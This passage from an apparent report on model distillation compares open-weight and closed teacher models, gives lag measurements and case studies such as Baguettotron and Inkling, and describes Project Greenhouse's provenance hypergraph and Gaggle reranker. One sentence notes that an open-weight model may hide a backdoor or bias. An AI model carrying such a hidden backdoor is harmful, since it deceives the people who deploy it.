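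The copies trained with and without a teacher need equal computing budgets, but what counts towards the budget depends on the purpose of the test. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens, which would cost around $40,000 from a teacher priced at $10 per million tokens. A group deciding whether to buy that text should give the copy without a teacher an extra $40,000 worth of computing time. Someone asking whether distillation saves computing overall would also have to count the computing used to train the teacher. DeepSeek's 32B comparison trains the same base model with and without a teacher, but it does not equalise computing in either sense.

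The test questions should be newer than all of the models, to avoid contamination, and there should be many of them. DeepSeek reported its students' AIME scores only for the 2024 competition, which has 30 questions. Its 14B and 32B students scored 2.9 points apart on that test, which is less than one question is worth.

Base models that have never learned from a teacher are now hard to find. Web pages contain so many reasoning traces that Millidge doubts whether Microsoft removed them all from the training data of a recent model. To avoid such traces, DeepSeek used Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version, so a small model can learn some of this reasoning without copying it from a teacher. To repeat the test now,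 researchers must either use a base model that is more than two years old or filter the traces out of the training text themselves and pretrain a new one.

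## Can open teachers replace closed ones?

Groups can now often download a capable teacher model. By one recent measurement, the leading open-weight model in December 2026 was about three months behind closed models, and several groups have trained good students mostly on the output of open-weight teachers. But an open-weight teacher may itself have been trained on a closed model's output, so switching to one does not always remove the closed model's influence.

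### What the weights provide and what they leave out

A group that keeps its own copy of an open teacher's weights can regenerate or extend a dataset with the same model years later. It also controls the system prompt and temperature, and it can look up the probability of any token, which makes white-box distillation possible. The group loses most of these benefits if it rents the model from a host.

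Some open models' licences are also much more permissive than a closed provider's terms. Thinking Machines Lab released its first open-weight model, Inkling, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not ban training competing models (Willison, 2026, *Inkling*).

Lin and colleagues, who run Project Greenhouse at the University of Waterloo, object to relying on open-weight models for two main reasons. Developers often don't disclose the training data, so an organisation can't check whether the data meet its standards for licensing or privacy. The model may also have a political bias or a backdoor, and running it offline removes neither. Further training can correct problems that somebody has tested for, but it doesn't prove that the model has no others.

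The other objection is that a developer may stop releasing weights, or release the next version under a stricter licence. Users can go on fine-tuning the old checkpoint, but they can't rebuild the model with different data or a different design, a situation Lin and colleagues call a "dead end". This hardly matters for a finished dataset, because the old weights can still regenerate it, but it matters more to a group that wants its teacher to keep improving.

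Hardware is the most immediate obstacle. Inkling has 975 billion parameters. Thinking Machines Lab also provides a compressed version that uses about four bits per parameter, but even this takes up roughly 490 gigabytes, more than six processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold.

### The lag in days

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones:

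lag at release = day the weights became public − first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Kimi's release. On 3 December, 93 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached it, Kimi was still the best open-weight model.

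| Open-weight model | Lag when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

Ergo was the best open-weight model from an American developer, so the American and Chinese leaders were about three months apart on this measure. The five figures show no steady trend.

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends heavily on when the lag is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 to 93 days only because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight release. A lag in days also doesn't measure the difference in ability. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points, 31 more than Kimi. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

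A single index also hides large differences between subjects. In benchmark results that Thinking Machines Lab published in July 2026, the open-weight GLM 5.2 trailed Claude Fable 5 by 0.7 points on competition mathematics (AIME 2026) but by 18 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering. A group building a mathematics dataset might therefore lose very little by choosing an open-weight teacher, while one collecting records of long programming tasks could lose a lot.

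### Stronger models and better teachers

Benchmark scores are in any case a poor guide to how well a model teaches. Guha, Marten and colleagues, who built OpenThoughts 3 in 2025, ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on the steps of their pipeline, including the choice of teacher. Students learned more from Alibaba's QwQ-32B than from DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scored higher on the reasoning tests that the students were preparing for. (This QwQ-32B is a later and stronger model than the QwQ-32B-Preview used in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap*.)

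They therefore had QwQ-32B write the answers for all 1.2 million examples, and trained a 7-billion-parameter student on them. They compared it with the 7B student that DeepSeek had taught with R1:

| Test | Student taught by QwQ-32B | Lead over DeepSeek's 7B student |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 53% | 15.3 points |
| LiveCodeBench | 51% | 17.2 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 54% | 20.5 points |

The choice of teacher explains only part of this lead, because the two students also differed in their prompts and number of examples. The lead on GPQA Diamond also depends on the testing procedure. DeepSeek reported 49.1% for its own student, which would reduce the gap from twenty points to about five. The experiments that varied the teacher are better evidence that the stronger model taught less well.

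According to Lambert, the OpenThoughts and Olmo teams also found it very hard to update their recipes to use the strongest models as teachers. For simpler work, a tiny teacher may be enough. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper from the AI company PleIAs and several European universities, cites a project called BeyondWeb, which rewrote web pages as training data and found diminishing returns from using models with more than about 3 billion parameters for the rewriting.

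Some critics suspect that using an open-weight teacher is "distillation washing", a way to get a closed model's abilities without calling its API. Lambert thinks the uncertainty about which teacher works best weakens this accusation, since open-weight models may be easier to distil from. But OpenThoughts compared two open-weight teachers, QwQ-32B and R1, so its result does not show that the best open-weight teacher matches the best closed one.

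### Four working cases

Four recent projects used open-weight teachers for most or all of their synthetic data. *KORMo* describes a Korean and English model, and *It's All Training* describes a family of small models called Baguettotron. The other two projects are Ai2's Olmo 3 and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling.

| Model | Main teachers | What the developers released | Result | Remaining dependence |
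|---|---|---|---|---|
| KORMo-10B | Qwen models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS | Weights, data, code and logs | Comparable to open-weight multilingual models | Teachers with undisclosed training data |
| Olmo 3 7B | Mostly Qwen models | Weights, data and code | 66.9% on MMLU (base model), against 73.1% for Qwen3.5-4B | The same, and some preference data from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o |
| Baguettotron-600M | Small models that had learned from Gemini 2.5 Pro | Weights and data | 4.7 points behind Qwen3-0.6B on multiple-choice tests | 81,264 calls to Gemini |
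| Inkling | Open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5 | Weights | Ahead of Kimi K2.5 on 15 of 18 capability tests | Kimi's undisclosed training data |

(MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.)

KORMo's developers needed synthetic data because there is much less Korean text on the web than English. They trained a 10.8-billion-parameter model from scratch, and 68.74% of its Korean training text was synthetic. The training remained stable, and they published everything, so other people can retrain the model or examine any document in the dataset. One of the teachers, GPT-OSS, comes from OpenAI. Using it doesn't require OpenAI's service, which could be retired, but only OpenAI knows what data GPT-OSS was trained on.

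Olmo 3's developers built on OpenThoughts, and therefore on answers from QwQ-32B. They have released more of their process than almost anyone else, but few groups could repeat it. Lin and colleagues cite about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the 32B reasoning model, on a cluster of 1,024 H100 processors. If the whole cluster was busy throughout, that is about 1.4 million processor-hours.

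Baguettotron's developers reduced the closed model's role to a small, one-time purchase:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced example questions, reasoning traces and answers, about 133 million tokens in all. At $10 per million, that much output would cost about $1,300.
2. The researchers fine-tuned smaller models on these examples. The one that wrote questions was an adapted version of Google's open-weight Gemma 3 12B.
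3. The smaller models then wrote almost 80 billion tokens of training text, called SYNTH, based on 58,698 Wikipedia articles.

The smaller models generated about 600 tokens for every token from Gemini. Baguettotron-600M trained only on SYNTH, with no separate fine-tuning stage, and scored 42.2% on 22 multiple-choice tests. The researchers also trained two models with the same architecture on Wikipedia pages and educational PDFs, then fine-tuned them to follow instructions. Those models scored 26.1% and 25.1%, about what guessing would give. Qwen3-0.6B scored higher than all three, but it had trained on roughly 230 times as many tokens as Baguettotron.

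SYNTH also limits the knowledge of models trained on it. The researchers asked the largest Baguettotron model about 600 Wikipedia subjects outside the set of source articles. It declined to answer 67% of the time, compared with 20% for subjects in the set. When it did answer, 62% of its checkable statements were correct, compared with 82% for subjects in the set. The recipe seems well suited to a small model that has to learn a defined body of text. The researchers say they would need a new pipeline to cover programming and long agent tasks.

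Inkling is by far the largest of the four, and its teachers had the smallest role. Thinking Machines Lab confirms that it used synthetic data from open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5, for an initial round of supervised fine-tuning. That round used a small fraction of the post-training compute, and most of the rest went into reinforcement learning.

The finished model, Inkling, scored 54.3% on SWE-bench Pro and 63.8% on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line. Kimi K2.5 scored 50.7% and 51.3%, so a student can evidently surpass the teacher it started from. But Inkling was still well behind Claude Fable 5, which scored 80.0% and 84.6%. These scores also don't show how much Kimi's data contributed, because the company did not publish results for a version trained without it.

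### What an open teacher learned from

If an open-weight teacher learned from a closed model's outputs, the student can pick up the closed model's habits even though the student's developers never used the closed service. Inkling may be an example of this indirect dependence, but outsiders can't trace its chain of teachers back far enough to know.

The link from Kimi K2.5 to Inkling is certain, because Thinking Machines Lab names Kimi K2.5. Claude may be an earlier link, since Anthropic accused companies including Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, of distilling it. The accusation does not establish that Moonshot used Claude's answers to train Kimi K2.5. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) announces the release of the finished model's weights, and NVIDIA, which hosts the model, lists the labelling of its training data as undisclosed. Nobody outside Moonshot can therefore confirm whether Claude influenced Inkling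 through Kimi.

Even the certain link, to Kimi, is easy to miss. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training Data Documentation* states only that the company "generates and uses synthetic data in the development of its AI services", although the launch announcement names Kimi. Other models may in turn learn from Inkling's output, because the company recommends a smaller version of Inkling for generating synthetic data.

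Reinforcement learning probably weakened any habits Inkling inherited. The company reports that the model's reasoning became more concise during this stage, although the company did not reward brevity directly, so at least one habit from the early fine-tuning did not last. The company also trained Inkling to answer directly on subjects that other models censor. Developers who only fine-tune a student on an open-weight teacher's answers have no later stage that could weaken the teacher's habits.

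Switching to an open-weight teacher therefore frees a group from a closed provider's service and terms, but a closed model's mistakes and style may still be in the data. The group may be unable to find out which model they came from.

### Project Greenhouse's map of training

Lin and colleagues propose a way to record such chains. They describe the training of a model as a directed hypergraph, *G* = (*V*, *E*). The vertices, *V*, are artifacts such as a collection of text, a set of labelled examples or a model's weights. The edges, *E*, are computations that turn some artifacts into others. An ordinary edge joins one vertex to another, but a hyperedge can join several at once, which suits training because a computation often needs more than one input. Each hyperedge has a set of inputs, *T*, and a set of outputs, *H*:

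*T* → *H*

Pretraining and then fine-tuning a model takes two of these:

{text collection} → {base model}

{base model, labelled examples} → {finished model}

Every vertex and edge can carry notes, such as the address of a dataset, the exact version of the code or the number of processor-hours used. Reproducing a result means rerunning one of the computations, and ablating the data means rerunning it with an input removed. If many groups published their records in a common format, a researcher could list every model that descends from a particular dataset or version of Qwen.

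Lin and colleagues define a model as fully open and sovereign if everything used to produce its weights, both artifacts and computations, is public and has no proprietary dependencies. They use openness to mean access and sovereignty to mean control. A company that keeps its whole process secret can therefore be sovereign without being open, and a university may have access to every file but lack the computing power to use them. Models built on Qwen or Kimi don't meet this definition because the data and recipes behind Qwen's and Kimi's weights are not public.

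The definition requires the materials to be available, but doesn't guarantee that they work. Lin and colleagues treat reproducibility as a separate question and expect repeated training to give similar results rather than identical weights. They fine-tuned their own model four times, and its average scores varied by about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Lin and colleagues do not settle whether a model trained on a dataset generated by a closed model could count as fully open and sovereign if the researchers published the dataset, the prompts and the code. This is the most important question for synthetic data, and they expect the answer to depend on the organisation and the context. They suspect that an important consideration is whether the dependence on the closed model is one-time or continuing. They also ask whether it would matter if an open-weight model had generated the data, since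 others could then recreate it.

Read literally, the definition rules out a closed teacher, because the teacher is a proprietary dependency upstream of the model. But it would also rule out nearly everything else if researchers traced dependencies far enough. Lin and colleagues accept that tracing has to stop somewhere, and they stop at widely used public datasets. They anticipate the objection that this is arbitrary, because a dataset can conceal filtering and synthetic text just as weights can. They reply that people can inspect a dataset and remove individual examples, which they can't do with weights. This is a good reason to prefer a published dataset to an undocumented model, but it is weaker when a closed model has filtered the data, because people can't inspect the examples it removed.

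### The Gaggle reranker

Project Greenhouse's first models, a family of rerankers called Gaggle, show how much depends on where the tracing stops. A simple keyword search first finds 100 documents for a query. The reranker then processes the query with one document at a time and compares the scores it gives "true" and "false" as the next word after "Relevant:". It sorts the documents by the result.

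Lin and colleagues pretrained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on 287 billion tokens from ClimbMix, a public dataset. *Nemotron-CLIMB* (2025) describes how NVIDIA refined the dataset's mixture of sources through repeated trials. Pretraining took about 1,600 GPU-hours, or a little over eight days on one server with eight H100s. Lin and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on about 250,000 labelled queries in four runs, using one or two GPUs at a time, and averaged the resulting weights.

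They tested it on two groups of search tasks, TREC Deep Learning and BEIR. The measure, nDCG@10, is higher when the most relevant documents are near the top of the first ten results.

| Reranker | TREC Deep Learning | BEIR |
|---|---|---|
| None (keyword search alone) | 0.393 | 0.398 |
| RankZephyr 7B, taught by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0.621 | Not tested |
| Qwen3-Reranker 4B | 0.615 | 0.541 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, without special training | 0.633 | 0.554 |
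| Gaggle | 0.641 | 0.547 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, without special training | 0.653 | 0.572 |
| Best possible order of the 100 documents | 0.789 | 0.735 |

Gaggle had the highest average of all the fine-tuned rerankers in the comparison, including RankZephyr, which was trained on rankings by closed models. It came close to GPT-6.1 Sol, a much more capable general model. Lin and colleagues lost little quality by pretraining their own base model. When they applied the same fine-tuning to the open-weight MiniCPM5-2B, at a lower learning rate, it scored 0.642 and 0.551, against 0.641 and 0.544 for a single Gaggle run.

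They also tried using Gaggle as its own teacher. They used a trained copy to find relevance labels that looked wrong, and removing these raised the BEIR average from 0.544 to 0.548. Also training a new copy to match the first one's scores brought no clear further gain.

Lin and colleagues say that their recipe needs no external synthetic data or teacher-provided knowledge. That is true of the text on which they fine-tuned Gaggle, but closed models had revised the labels. The examples come from RLHN, a dataset that other Waterloo researchers had made with Jimmy Lin, Greenhouse's first author. Lin and colleagues say that "a small LLM" and "a stronger LLM" helped build it. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identify the two as GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*.

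Thakur and colleagues wanted to correct a common fault in search datasets. People mark one or two passages as relevant to each query, and training treats other similar passages as irrelevant, although many of them do answer it. GPT-4o mini looked for such passages, and GPT-4o checked the ones it found. The researchers then relabelled the confirmed passages as relevant. In MS MARCO, the largest of the seven datasets, GPT-4o confirmed at least one for more than half of the queries. As a hypergraph, the chain is:

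{original search datasets, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o} → {RLHN}

{ClimbMix} → {base model}

{base model, RLHN} → {Gaggle}

Gaggle is fully open and sovereign if its training data is traced back only as far as RLHN, where Lin and colleagues prefer to stop. Tracing it one step further leads to two closed models, including GPT-4o, which OpenAI is about to retire. Since labels count as synthetic data, part of Gaggle's training data is synthetic and came from OpenAI.

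The closed models' contribution was probably modest. In tests by Thakur and colleagues, relabelling raised the BEIR averages of two other search models by 0.7 and 1.4 points on a 100-point scale. Lin and colleagues did not measure the effect directly by training Gaggle on the same examples with their original labels, but anyone still could, because the original datasets are public. Open-source models may also be able to replace GPT-4o in this role, since *ARHN* (2026) uses them for the same kind of relabelling.

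Reranking is a narrow task. Gaggle only scores documents and doesn't write answers, plan searches or use tools. Its base model got 49.3% on MMLU, compared with 73.1% for the slightly larger Qwen3.5-4B. Lin and colleagues admit that reranking may be so easy that almost any modern language model can learn it. They want to build models for every part of an automated search system, but expect that early versions may still need a closed model to coordinate the work and combine the results.
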